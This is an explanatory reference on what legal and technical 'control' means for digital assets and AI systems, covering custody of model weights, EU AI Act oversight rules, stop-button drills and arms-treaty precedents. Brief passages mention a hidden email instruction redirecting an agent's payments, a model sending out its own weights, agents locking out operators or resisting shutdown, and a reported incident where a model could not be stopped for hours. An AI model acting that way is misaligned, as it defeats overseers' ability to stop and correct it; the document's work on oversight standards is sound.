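The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2017) wrote the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, which countries can adopt for bills of lading and similar documents. Under Article 11, an electronic record meets a legal requirement to possess the paper document if a reliable method establishes a person's exclusive control of the record and identifies that person. The Model Law does not define control. According to its explanatory note, control takes the place of possession, and the Model Law does not change any country's concept of possession.

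The drafters also gave up on requiring a unique record. They accepted that nobody may be able to guarantee that an electronic document cannot be copied, and pointed out that paper offers no absolute guarantee either. They settled for "singularity", which means reliably identifying the one record that entitles its holder to the goods, even if other copies exist.

*Control per MLETR* (Kunzelmann, 2026), a set of slides from the UN's International Trade Law Division, contrasts the Model Law with the Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law (UNIDROIT, 2023), which come from an intergovernmental body that works on harmonising private law. The Model Law can leave control undefined because it only connects electronic records to existing law on paper documents. Principle 6 of the UNIDROIT principles defines control and requires it to be exclusive, because the principles use control to decide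 matters such as when an innocent buyer gets good title. One of Kunzelmann's slides is headed "Purpose is everything", which is also a fair summary of the case law on possession.

The UK Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* (2023) is shorter than the American section and in some ways clearer. It applies to an electronic document only if a reliable system does the following:

- It distinguishes the document from any copies.
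- It protects the document against unauthorised changes.
- It prevents more than one person from exercising control at any one time.
- It lets anyone who can exercise control demonstrate this.
- It ensures that a transfer deprives the previous holder of control.

People exercise control when they use, transfer or otherwise dispose of the document. Merely reading it does not count as use, and the Act treats people who act jointly as one person. A person can legally possess a document that passes the test, just as they can possess a paper one. An ordinary scan attached to an email would fail the test.

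American law has a similar rule for chattel paper, the records of debts secured on goods such as cars. In the version that Counsel Stack reproduces, the system must let a purchaser readily tell whether each electronic copy is authoritative. The rule allows for copies by giving legal importance only to the authoritative ones.

A second British law, the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), does not mention control. English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, such as a debt. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that some digital assets do not fit easily into either category. Under the Act's one operative section, falling outside both categories does not by itself prevent a thing from being property. The Act does not specify which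 things qualify, so it leaves open whether a court would treat a model's weights as property.

The Law Commission recommended that a group of technical experts provide practical guidance on control. This led to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Report on Control of Digital Assets*, published on 19 March 2026. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes it as a reference guide for judges and lawyers, not a legal opinion. A guide is easier to revise than a statute when the technology changes, but it sets no requirements that an inspector could enforce.

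### Leaving out the state of mind

None of the elements in section 12-105 depends on what the holder knows or intends. Someone who has not thought about their private key for months can have the same powers as someone who checks it every morning. In *United States v. Little*, by contrast, the prosecution needed evidence of intent, which a jury could infer from a lock on a door and a remark to a landlady. A lender who must quickly decide whether to accept a borrower's bitcoin as security cannot weigh evidence of intent as a jury would, but she can ask the borrower to move a small amount from one address to another and see whether it arrives.

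The drafters could leave out the holder's state of mind because they were not trying to blame anybody. They also left out whether the holder is entitled to the asset. Under the 2023 Act, a person exercises control by using a document "whether or not the person has a legal right to do so", and the Model Law's explanatory note likewise does not limit control to legitimate control. A thief can therefore have control of an asset while other rules decide whether he must return it. Separating control from entitlement is useful for AI because an investigator could report that a thief controls a copy of a model without suggesting that he has any right to it.

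A statute can define custody of a model's weights by power alone. Defining supervision that way would work less well, because the freight company could then count as supervisors people who never agreed to watch its agent.

The definitions are also less exact than they appear. The Model Law requires a method "as reliable as appropriate" for its function. Both it and the 2023 Act list factors that may count towards reliability, including the security of the hardware and software and how often an independent body audits the system, but neither sets a threshold for reliability. These factors are also worth examining in an AI laboratory.

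The Model Law also accepts a method if someone proves that it worked in practice. That is reasonable for a bill of lading, because people can check whether the goods reached the right buyer. But a developer could not show that its AI model was secure this way, because someone could have stolen the model without anyone noticing.

### Secure, stolen and published weights

None of these laws would fit a model's weights well, but the elements of section 12-105 are still a good way to work out what a developer has and what it can lose.

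| Can the developer... | Weights only on its own servers | After a thief copies them | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy substantially all the benefit? | Yes | Yes, though the thief can too | Yes, though so can anyone with suitable computers |
| Prevent others from doing so? | Yes | Not the thief, or anyone he gives a copy | No |
| Transfer exclusive control? | Only if it sends a copy and deletes all its own | No | No |
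| Identify itself as having these powers? | Yes | Only over its own copies | Only over its own copies |

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers largely satisfies the first two elements. It can run the model and sell access to it, and it can refuse any customer. It probably keeps several copies so that many people can use the model at once, but the copies matter only if someone else has one. The Model Law's explanatory note recognises that a person can have exclusive control over a record that exists in several copies.

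The transfer requirement is harder for the developer to meet. If it sells the weights and sends the buyer a file, it still has the original. It can promise to delete every copy, but the buyer cannot check, and no ledger will stop the seller from using a copy it kept. Secure weights therefore fail this requirement, which makes an asset easy to trade. A safety rule can omit it, because a model doesn't have to be sellable to be kept safe. The rule should instead cover who can get a copy out of the building.

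An inspector can check this fairly directly. She could ask for a list of every account that can read the weights, then try to export a dummy file of the same size from an account that should not be able to. She could also check how quickly data can leave the servers that hold the weights. If they can send out only a gigabyte an hour, copying a terabyte of weights over the network would take about six weeks, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. These tests measure how hard it would be to break exclusivity, but they cannot prove that nobody has already done so.

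If a thief copies the weights, the developer's servers still hold the model and work as before, but the developer can no longer stop the thief from using, sharing or retraining it. The thief doesn't have exclusive control either, because he can't stop the developer from doing the same. Under the test in section 12-105, nobody now controls the model as a whole, although the developer and the thief each control the copies on their own machines.

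Someone whose bitcoin key is stolen may still be able to regain exclusive control of the bitcoin. If she sends it to a new address before the thief moves it, the thief's copy of the key becomes useless. A developer whose model weights have leaked has no comparable way to make a stolen copy useless. Police might seize the thief's computer, but they could not be sure that it held the only stolen copy.

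Whether a developer controls a model depends on which copies are counted. A shutdown duty has to refer to particular copies, but a duty to keep a model secure has to refer to every copy, wherever it is. If the security duty covered only the copies on the developer's own servers, the developer would still comply after someone stole the model.

Publishing a model's weights ends exclusivity much as theft does, except that the developer chose it. The developer has given away the downloaded copies, and no one who downloads the model can exclude anyone else from it. Whether this is bad depends on the model. Exclusivity matters a lot if the model can help someone build a biological weapon. It has little safety value for a model that labels holiday photographs, and publication lets outside researchers examine the model and companies run it without depending on its developer.

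Commercial law's rules on control of digital assets cover a record only if one person, or a group that shares the power, can exclude everyone else. UNCITRAL's *Preparatory work on updating the Model Law on Secured Transactions* (2026) records concerns that experts raised at a UN meeting in February 2026 about lenders taking ordinary data as security. Many people can use data at once without excluding each other, there may be several copies, and it might not be possible to stop a borrower who defaulted from continuing to use the data. The experts did not settle how a lender could get the exclusivity it usually needs.

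Marking one copy of a model as authoritative, as the law does for chattel paper, would not make the other copies worthless. The law can make a duplicate bill of lading worthless by requiring carriers to ignore it, because a bill is valuable only if a carrier will hand over goods for it. A model's weights are valuable because they work when someone runs them, so an unauthorised copy will write software or plan a lorry's route just as well as the authorised one.

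A technical version of the idea is more promising. A developer could encrypt the weights so that any copy, including a stolen one, would run only on a computer with the key. The developer would then have to guard a short key instead of an enormous file. This protection would fail if somebody obtained the key or copied the weights while they were decrypted for use.

### Controlling a file and controlling what it does

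Someone could have perfect custody of an AI model's weights and still lack most of what people mean by control of an AI. Similarly, a merchant may have exclusive control of an electronic bill of lading while the coffee it covers is getting wet on a ship in a storm. Experts at a UN meeting made a related distinction for tokens, which are digital records that can represent something else, such as goods or a debt. Control of a token is separate from control of rights in the underlying asset, and what a lender can claim still depends mainly on the law that governs the asset.

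The freight company's agent runs on weights that only the developer holds. Its actions on a particular night also depend on the company's instructions, the software it can use and the messages it receives. A careless manager could send thirty lorries to the wrong depot by changing one line of those instructions. A supplier's email could contain hidden text telling the agent to pay a different bank account. Neither would change the weights, so the developer would still pass every test of exclusivity.

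OpenAI's incident in September 2026 shows the difference between controlling a model's file and controlling the model. OpenAI failed for hours to stop the model, but the reports mention no theft of its weights. If nobody took them, OpenAI had exclusive control of the file the whole time.

Under Section 12-105, a person's power can be exclusive even if the system is programmed to cause "a transfer or loss of control". This makes sense for a loan in which software will pass the borrower's bitcoin to the lender after a missed payment, since the borrower can still have control until then. But if an AI agent were programmed to lock its operators out at midnight, it would be reckless to certify at 11 p.m. that they had it under control. The statute establishes who has the powers now, but a safety rule also has to consider what the system is about to do.

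Someone can also control a running system without exclusive control of its weights. If the freight company runs an open model on its own servers, thousands of other people may have the same weights, but the company can still stop its own agent. It would fail a rule that required everyone to have exclusive control of the weights, however well it supervised its lorries.

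## Criteria for oversight standards

An auditor checking whether somebody controls an AI system has much the same difficulty as a jury, because control leaves little direct evidence. Juries usually infer it from circumstances, such as the lock on Cody Little's door. Some legislatures have also created presumptions, under which jurors may or must reach a certain conclusion once the prosecution has proved some other fact.

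### Guns in a handbag

On 28 March 1973 police stopped a car for speeding on the New York Thruway, with three men and a sixteen-year-old girl inside. An officer saw a pistol sticking out of the girl's open handbag, which held two large loaded handguns. Police then pried open the trunk and found a machine gun and over a pound of heroin. Under New York law, a gun's presence in a car was "presumptive evidence" that everyone in the car possessed it, with a few exceptions. The jury convicted all four of possessing the handguns. It acquitted them of possessing the machine gun and heroin, although a witness had seen two of them put something in the trunk that morning.

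The men argued that the presumption was unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). Justice Stevens wrote that a mandatory presumption requires jurors to find possession once the prosecution has proved presence, at least unless the defendant offers some evidence against it, while a permissive one only allows them to do so. He thought the trial judge had clearly presented this presumption as permissive, and that the acquittals showed the jurors knew they could reject it. A permissive presumption is valid if, on the facts of the case, the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. Here the guns were too big for the bag and in plain view, and Stevens thought it very unlikely that they were the girl's alone.

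Justice Powell, for the four dissenters, replied that merely being in a car with a handgun does not make it more likely than not that a person possesses it. *Mandatory and Permissive Presumptions in Criminal Cases* (1988), a law journal article, criticised the distinction as confusing and of no practical use. That may be right about trials, since jurors may not feel very free to refuse a conclusion when a judge tells them the law permits it. But the distinction is useful for an inspector. She might reasonably suspect from a list of employees with passwords that somebody was in control, but no rule should require her to accept the list as proof.

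Stevens also discussed two earlier cases about illegal stills. In both, the judge told the jury it could infer guilt from the defendant's presence at the still. The court upheld one man's conviction for carrying on the business of a still but set aside another's for possessing one. Differences in the judges' instructions explained much of this, but Stevens also thought presence was much better evidence of taking some part in the business than of possession. Similarly, an operator's login at two in the morning is good evidence that she was on duty but poor evidence that she could have stopped the agent.

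### The burden of proof

At a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove possession because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison. A safety standard should instead put the burden of proof on whoever claims to have control. The company running the system usually holds the evidence, since it keeps the logs, employs the operator and can run a test whenever it likes. It also profits from the system. If an inspector had to prove that control was missing, a company that kept no logs would be the hardest to fail.

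English law similarly requires a defendant such as Cyprian Okoro to prove his innocent explanation for a file, because he knows more about it than the police do.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer can be unfair where nobody could meet it. A developer cannot prove, for example, that no thief has ever copied its model. A reasonable rule would require the developer to demonstrate what it can, such as who is able to export the weights, and the rest would be recorded as unproven. The burden should also depend on how dangerous the system is. It would be unreasonable to require a café to run night drills on a program that suggests soups.

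The amount of proof required also matters. "More likely than not" was enough for the presumption in *Allen*, but under the same threshold a stop button that worked 51 times in 100 would pass.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but no company has to comply with it yet. It covers "high-risk" systems and was due to apply to many of them from August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have EU safety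 rules.

The article requires the provider (usually the developer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to... | What an auditor could do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Plant faulty outputs and count how many she catches | How many she has to catch |
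| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Compare her decisions when the system is right and when it is wrong | Whether awareness is enough if she still defers |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask her to explain a sample of outputs | How many she has to get right |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Ask her to reverse a decision | Whether the reversal comes in time to matter |
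| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Press the button and time it | How long it may take |

An auditor could test every one of these abilities, which is more than most definitions of meaningful human control allow. The term "safe state" is also useful because it excludes a stop that strands thirty lorries on a motorway. But the article has no pass marks, so two auditors could run the same tests and reach opposite conclusions.

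The fifth paragraph is more exact about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in some policing and border work. Either person can therefore prevent action by not verifying the match. A log would show whether both approved it, but it would be harder to tell whether the second person looked at the face or just clicked after the first.

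Under a separate article, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the provider of most stand-alone systems assesses its own compliance before selling them. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. If regulators adopt such a standard for Article 14, a failed drill should be enough to rebut the presumption.

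The Act may not cover the freight company's agent at all. Its list of high-risk uses does not include dispatching lorries, though it does include assigning work to drivers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

### The EU Code and a deleted line in California

The EU Code of Practice applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Its final version lists loss of human control among four systemic risks (Gilbert + Tobin, *EU's general purpose AI code*). The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) sets out a process for managing each risk. The developer defines levels of risk, tests the model against them, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not. The suggested safeguards include monitoring the model's output, releasing it in stages, and defending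 against a model that could undermine the other safeguards. The developer must also assign responsibility within the company for each risk and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

An auditor could check that a developer had written all this down and kept to it. However, each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, so a developer with low standards would find it easier to comply. The Code defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to shut a model down, but none of its measures sets a time limit for doing so.

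One of the Code's more definite rules gives a developer five days to report a serious security breach after becoming aware of it. Such breaches include a copy of a model's weights leaving the developer's servers, whether a thief took it or the model sent it out itself. A developer that never looks for breaches may therefore never have to report one. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, the Code also leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear and gives developers some leeway in implementing its measures.

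California nearly adopted a more useful rule. A July 2025 amendment to SB 53 would have required large developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled, but the enacted law omits this duty. It requires large developers to publish their approach to identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and to managing the risk that a model they use internally evades oversight. A developer could do both without disclosing whether it can shut down any copy of a model.

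The deleted duty was modest, since a developer could have complied by answering "no", but a developer who answered "yes" would have made a public claim that somebody could test.

### A technical specification for controllability

Engineers have defined control more exactly than legislators have. Under ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, a controllable system must be able to show a controller enough of its state to be controlled, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is in an "out of control state" when it "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions".

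This definition has several advantages over those in the debate on loss of control. It does not depend on whether anyone has died or whether recovery would be expensive, so an operator could apply it within a minute of pressing the button. It requires a controller to be authorised, which excludes a thief with a stolen password. It also counts uncertain states as unsafe. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not assume that all is well when it cannot tell what its agent is doing.

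The treatment of handovers is also useful. One controller releases the control points, such as a switch or a command channel, and another takes them over. If the freight company's operator signs off at 6:00 and her replacement signs in at 6:07, nobody has control for seven minutes, during which three or four lorries leave. An inspector could find every such gap in a year's logs in an afternoon.

The definition has no minimum duration, so on a literal reading a system is out of control whenever its network connection drops for a second. The introduction says that a transfer of control should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time, which is no more exact than Article 14. ISO/IEC also allow the controller to be "another external agent", which need not be human. This makes engineering sense, because a simple program can cut off an agent faster than a person can. But a company could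 then satisfy both conditions by having one program supervise another with no human involved.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a 37-page draft (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), sets rules for how the company's models should behave. Its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft published the draft for consultation in September 2026 and was not yet using it in training. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that a revised version is due towards the end of the year and will guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

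Microsoft's draft code of conduct bars its AI models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). It also requires a model to fail a task that it could complete only by working around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

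An auditor could test that last rule quite easily. She could tell the freight agent to get a load to Leeds by six when the only available driver has used up his legal hours, and see whether the agent reports that it cannot. She could test for resistance by interrupting the agent during a few hundred tasks. Hidden reasoning is much harder to test for, because a model that hides its reasoning very well would produce the same result as one that hides nothing.

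These rules would make a model easier to control, but they do not ensure that anyone is controlling it. A perfectly obedient agent will keep sending lorries to the wrong depot until somebody tells it to stop. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also concentrates on the model. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Testing for this before release is sensible, but it would not detect cases where a company cannot stop its agent because the only person with the password has left.

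### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The company that made a model holds much of the evidence about it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

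OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are an improvement on a company's own assurances. METR has already published a finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated the speed-up from internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it.

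Results about control should need less redaction. A competitor gains little from learning that a company's staff took eleven minutes to stop a model or failed three drills out of twenty. A standard could therefore require evaluators to publish the measured times and failures in full, perhaps after a short delay if the company needs to fix a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Evaluators at a developer also cannot see into the freight company's control room, so someone else would have to check whether the operator was awake.

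### Six criteria

The table below is this reference's own assessment. Its pass marks are meant for a system that could injure people and do not appear in any of the rules above. The last column shows how well an outsider could check each criterion.

| Criterion | Measurement | Possible pass mark | Who proves it | How to meet it on paper only | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Harmful actions from the first fault until the system halts, in a surprise drill | No more than a number fixed beforehand | Deployer | Time only the stop command, with someone already watching | Well |
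| Ability to change behaviour | Share of actions that follow a new instruction | All of the next 50, starting within 10 minutes | Deployer, or developer if the fault is in the model | Show that the settings page accepts the change | Well |
| Knowledge of limits | Planted faults the overseer catches, and good actions she blocks | 80% of faults, including half of those that look normal, with under 2% of good actions blocked | Deployer | File a training certificate | Fairly well |
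| An assigned person who accepts the task | Whether the person on the rota answers a surprise alarm | Within two minutes in 19 drills out of 20 | Deployer | Collect signatures on the rota | Well |
| Agreement among controllers | Each controller's separate account of who acts first, who can stop the system and who can restart it | The accounts match, one person can stop it, and two must agree to restart it | Developer and deployer | Circulate a policy that nobody reads | Fairly well |
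| Recovery of copies | Time to stop a sample of listed copies and to trace a planted dummy copy | An hour for the sample and a day for the dummy | Developer | List only the copies already known | Poorly |

Time to stop is measured by the number of harmful actions a system could take before it halts, because the same delay allows more harm in some systems than in others. An operator can take ten minutes to stop an agent that sends one email an hour, but not one that trades shares. OpenAI's 35-second halt would be only part of this measurement, which also depends on how quickly the system acts.

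The test of knowledge has to count good actions that the overseer blocks. Otherwise she could catch every fault by refusing everything.

Recovery of copies gets the lowest rating because no drill can reveal a copy that nobody knows about. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot meet this criterion, so an auditor should record it as "not met" rather than "not applicable". This result need not mean banning the model, but whoever decides on the release should know that nobody can reverse it.

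### The freight company's results

Suppose an inspector applies these criteria to the freight company over several months. She and the company agree beforehand that a fault may send out at most three lorries. For the drill on stopping time, she has the agent dispatch imaginary lorries to a depot that has closed. She also plants twenty faulty orders, twelve that look odd and eight that look normal.

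| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | The operator needs ten minutes to notice and one to stop the agent, and six lorries leave | Fail |
| Ability to change behaviour | All 50 actions follow the new instruction, but only the manager can enter it and he takes 40 minutes | Fail |
| Knowledge of limits | The operator catches 11 of the 12 odd orders and 2 of the 8 normal-looking ones, and blocks 1% of good orders | Fail |
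| An assigned person | Operators answer 19 of 20 alarms within two minutes | Pass |
| Agreement among controllers | The operator expects the developer's engineer to act first, and the engineer expects the operator to | Fail |
| Recovery of copies | The developer stops the sample in 20 minutes and finds the dummy in six hours | Pass |

Some of these failures would be easy to correct. The company could let the operator change the agent's instructions herself, and agree in writing with the developer that she acts first. To shorten the stopping time, it could install an alarm that alerts her sooner. It could also slow the agent to one lorry every five minutes. Only three would then leave in the eleven minutes she needs, and the company would pass even if she reacted no faster. Managers may dislike this because they paid partly for speed, but slowing a machine is often easier than getting a person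 to react more quickly.

The normal-looking orders are harder to catch. More training might help the operator a little, but a sensor at the tank that blocks the wrong grade of fuel would probably help more.

Meeting every pass mark would still leave considerable risk, because the chances multiply. Suppose the operator is at her post 95% of the time, recognises 80% of faults when present, and has a stop button that works 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that she stops a given fault is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 72%. With the 13 out of 20 faults she actually caught, it is about 59%. An auditor who only added up a point for each criterion met would miss this. The auditor should also estimate how many faults the safeguards together would fail to stop, and ask whether the public could accept that number.

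### Checklists and drills

A common objection to such standards is that checklists reward form over substance. A company that knows the six criteria will spend its money on meeting them and on appearing to meet them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The freight company could similarly put its best operator on duty whenever it expected an inspector. Another company might control its agent very well by unusual means and still fail because it had no rota.

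The objection is right about most of the paperwork in the fifth column of the table of criteria. An unannounced drill is different, because the easiest way to pass it reliably is to be able to stop the agent. The inspector chooses the night and the fault but doesn't need to consider how the company stops the agent, so the company with the unusual method would pass too.

A few drills prove little. If operators fail to answer one alarm in twenty, they will still pass ten drills in a row about 60% of the time. The company would need 59 successes in a row before an inspector could say, with 95% confidence, that its operators answer at least 95% of alarms. A pass mark of 19 out of 20 is a compromise. It catches most bad arrangements, since operators who answer only 80% of alarms would have about a 7% chance of passing, but operators who answer 95% would fail about a quarter of the time. A company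 that narrowly fails should therefore get a second set of drills before it loses its permission to run the agent.

Twenty drills a year is about one every two and a half weeks. Most could be false alarms that the operator has to answer, which cause almost no disruption. Only a few need to stop the real agent, since each real stop could strand lorries. Those few should include cutting off the computers it runs on, in case the agent behaves better in a drill than in an emergency.

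Inspectors would also have to keep changing the faults, or operators would learn to look for last year's. If the company later has a real incident, the inspector should compare the operator's response time with her drill times. A much slower response would suggest that she had learned to recognise the drills, and that the company's earlier passes should count for less.

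## Criteria for treaty language

A government can send an inspector into a freight company at night because the company has to obey its laws, but nobody has that kind of power over governments. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so its wording has to satisfy the states it is meant to restrain. Few governments may be willing to sign terms that would be easy to inspect.

### Control in arms treaties

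The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone "directly, or indirectly", but it does not define control.

An American treaty draft from March 1966 defined control as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon state. This is close to an operational criterion, because one can ask whether an ally could launch a weapon if Washington refused. The definition also suited the United States, which kept weapons in Europe for its allies to use in a war. In the early 1960s, Italian crews manned Jupiter missiles under a dual-key arrangement and could not fire them unless the Americans agreed, so under the draft's definition Italy did not control them.

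The Soviet Union wanted a wider ban because it feared that West Germany would get access to nuclear weapons through NATO. Its own 1965 draft would have barred non-nuclear states from any part in owning, controlling or using such weapons. The worry was reasonable, because an ally with trained crews and its own key may be unable to fire today, but very little would have to change before it could.

The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dropped the definition of control. In 1967 the United States told its allies that keeping American weapons on their territory involved no transfer of control unless somebody decided to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. Many non-aligned states have never accepted this interpretation. Russia criticised the practice for years, then used a similar argument in 2023, when it announced that it would station nuclear weapons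 in Belarus but keep control of them.

Leaving "control" undefined helped get the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty signed, but governments have argued about the word's meaning ever since. The treaty can operate despite this disagreement partly because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency don't have to measure control. They account for nuclear material, and the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. AI has no obvious equivalent. Governments could count advanced chips, but that would only indicate who can run a large model and wouldn't establish whether anyone can stop it.

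The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) relies less on any single word. Each member must destroy the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and any located in a place under its "jurisdiction or control". Members must also destroy weapons they abandoned in another member's territory, which is why Japan has been digging up and destroying shells that its army left in China in 1945.

These overlapping duties make it hard for a state to avoid responsibility by distinguishing between owning a weapon and controlling it. But a state may still be unable to carry them out. In June 2014 Islamic State fighters seized the Muthanna complex in Iraq, where two sealed bunkers held remnants of an old chemical weapons programme. Iraq still had jurisdiction over the site but had lost control of it, and told the United Nations that it could not carry out its duty to destroy the remnants for the time being.

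An AI treaty could borrow this structure. A state would then be responsible for a model that its army owns, a model that a company runs on servers in its territory, and perhaps a model that it published and then abandoned. The last duty would be much harder to perform than Japan's duty to deal with its abandoned shells, because a published model can be copied.

The rules on mines are the most encouraging precedent, because governments agreed to numerical limits that a tester can check. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, amended its protocol on mines. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

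The same protocol distinguishes losing control from giving it up. An army that lays anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms must fence and monitor the minefield. If enemy action forces it out of the area, the protocol can excuse it from that duty. If it leaves by choice, it must first clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for them. A treaty could make the same distinction for AI systems, so that a government could not claim to have lost control of a system it had neglected.

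### How courts fill the gaps

If a treaty leaves control undefined, judges may eventually have to supply a test. The International Court of Justice did so for armed groups in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the court to hold the United States responsible for their abuses. The judges accepted that American officials had helped to organise the contras and choose their targets, but held that this was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

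Thirteen years later, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that test too demanding for an organised army. In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), they had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces belonged to the Yugoslav side, because that determined whether the war was international and which protections the victims had. The judges required only "overall control", which a state has if it pays for and equips an armed group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activities, even if the state gives no orders about particular operations.

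The International Court of Justice returned to the question in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. It kept "effective control" as the test for holding a state responsible, but accepted that "overall control" might be suitable for classifying a conflict. As with possession, the meaning of control depended on what the judges needed it for. The Yugoslav tribunal had used "effective control" differently in the Čelebići case, to mean a commander's material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

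Suppose a government gives a militia a hundred autonomous drones, pays for their upkeep and helps to plan its campaign. One drone then attacks a market, and the government learns of the attack from the news. The government probably had overall control of the militia but not effective control of that attack. If a treaty on autonomous weapons referred only to "control", the government and the victims' lawyers could each cite credible precedent for their own reading of the word.

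States also cannot count on a court to fill gaps in a treaty. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case before the International Court of Justice gave its final judgment, and withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. Judges can rule only when someone brings a case they have the power to hear, and by then people have usually died.

### Five measures from December 2025

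A group of governmental experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the CCW since 2017. From 2024, its task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result might become a treaty or something weaker. Because the group worked by consensus, any of the CCW's 128 members could block a sentence.

*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's negotiating draft of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures that states "should" take to ensure it. Delegates argued over most of these measures at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of part of that session. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned delegates that the secretariat had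 not checked such transcripts, so individual words may be wrong.

Measure A puts the weapon under a responsible chain of command and requires a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and attacking targets. An outsider could check whether an officer signed an assessment before the attack, but not how hard the officer thought about it. China argued that "responsible" was subjective and that countries could not have a uniform standard for it. The United States wanted a separate measure on assessing a weapon's anticipated effects, including expected harm to civilians. That measure would at least specify what the assessment has to contain.

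Measure B requires that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They can do this by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon may make on its own. This is close to Wood's idea of control through limits set beforehand. It is also the easiest of the five measures to express in numbers. For example, five logged attacks when an officer authorised three would indicate a failure.

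By September the chair's version no longer mentioned the number of attacks. Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway called a limit on attacks very practical, because someone would have to reauthorise the weapon once it was reached. China found even the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive, but the ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum for any of these. A commander could meet a duty to set limits by choosing an enormous area and a period of five years.

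This measure required only that the people responsible be *able* to limit the weapon's effects. The United States objected, with good reason, that the law requires them actually to do so. Courts deciding possession cases can accept a power that nobody uses, but a power to limit a weapon's effects protects civilians near the target only if someone uses it.

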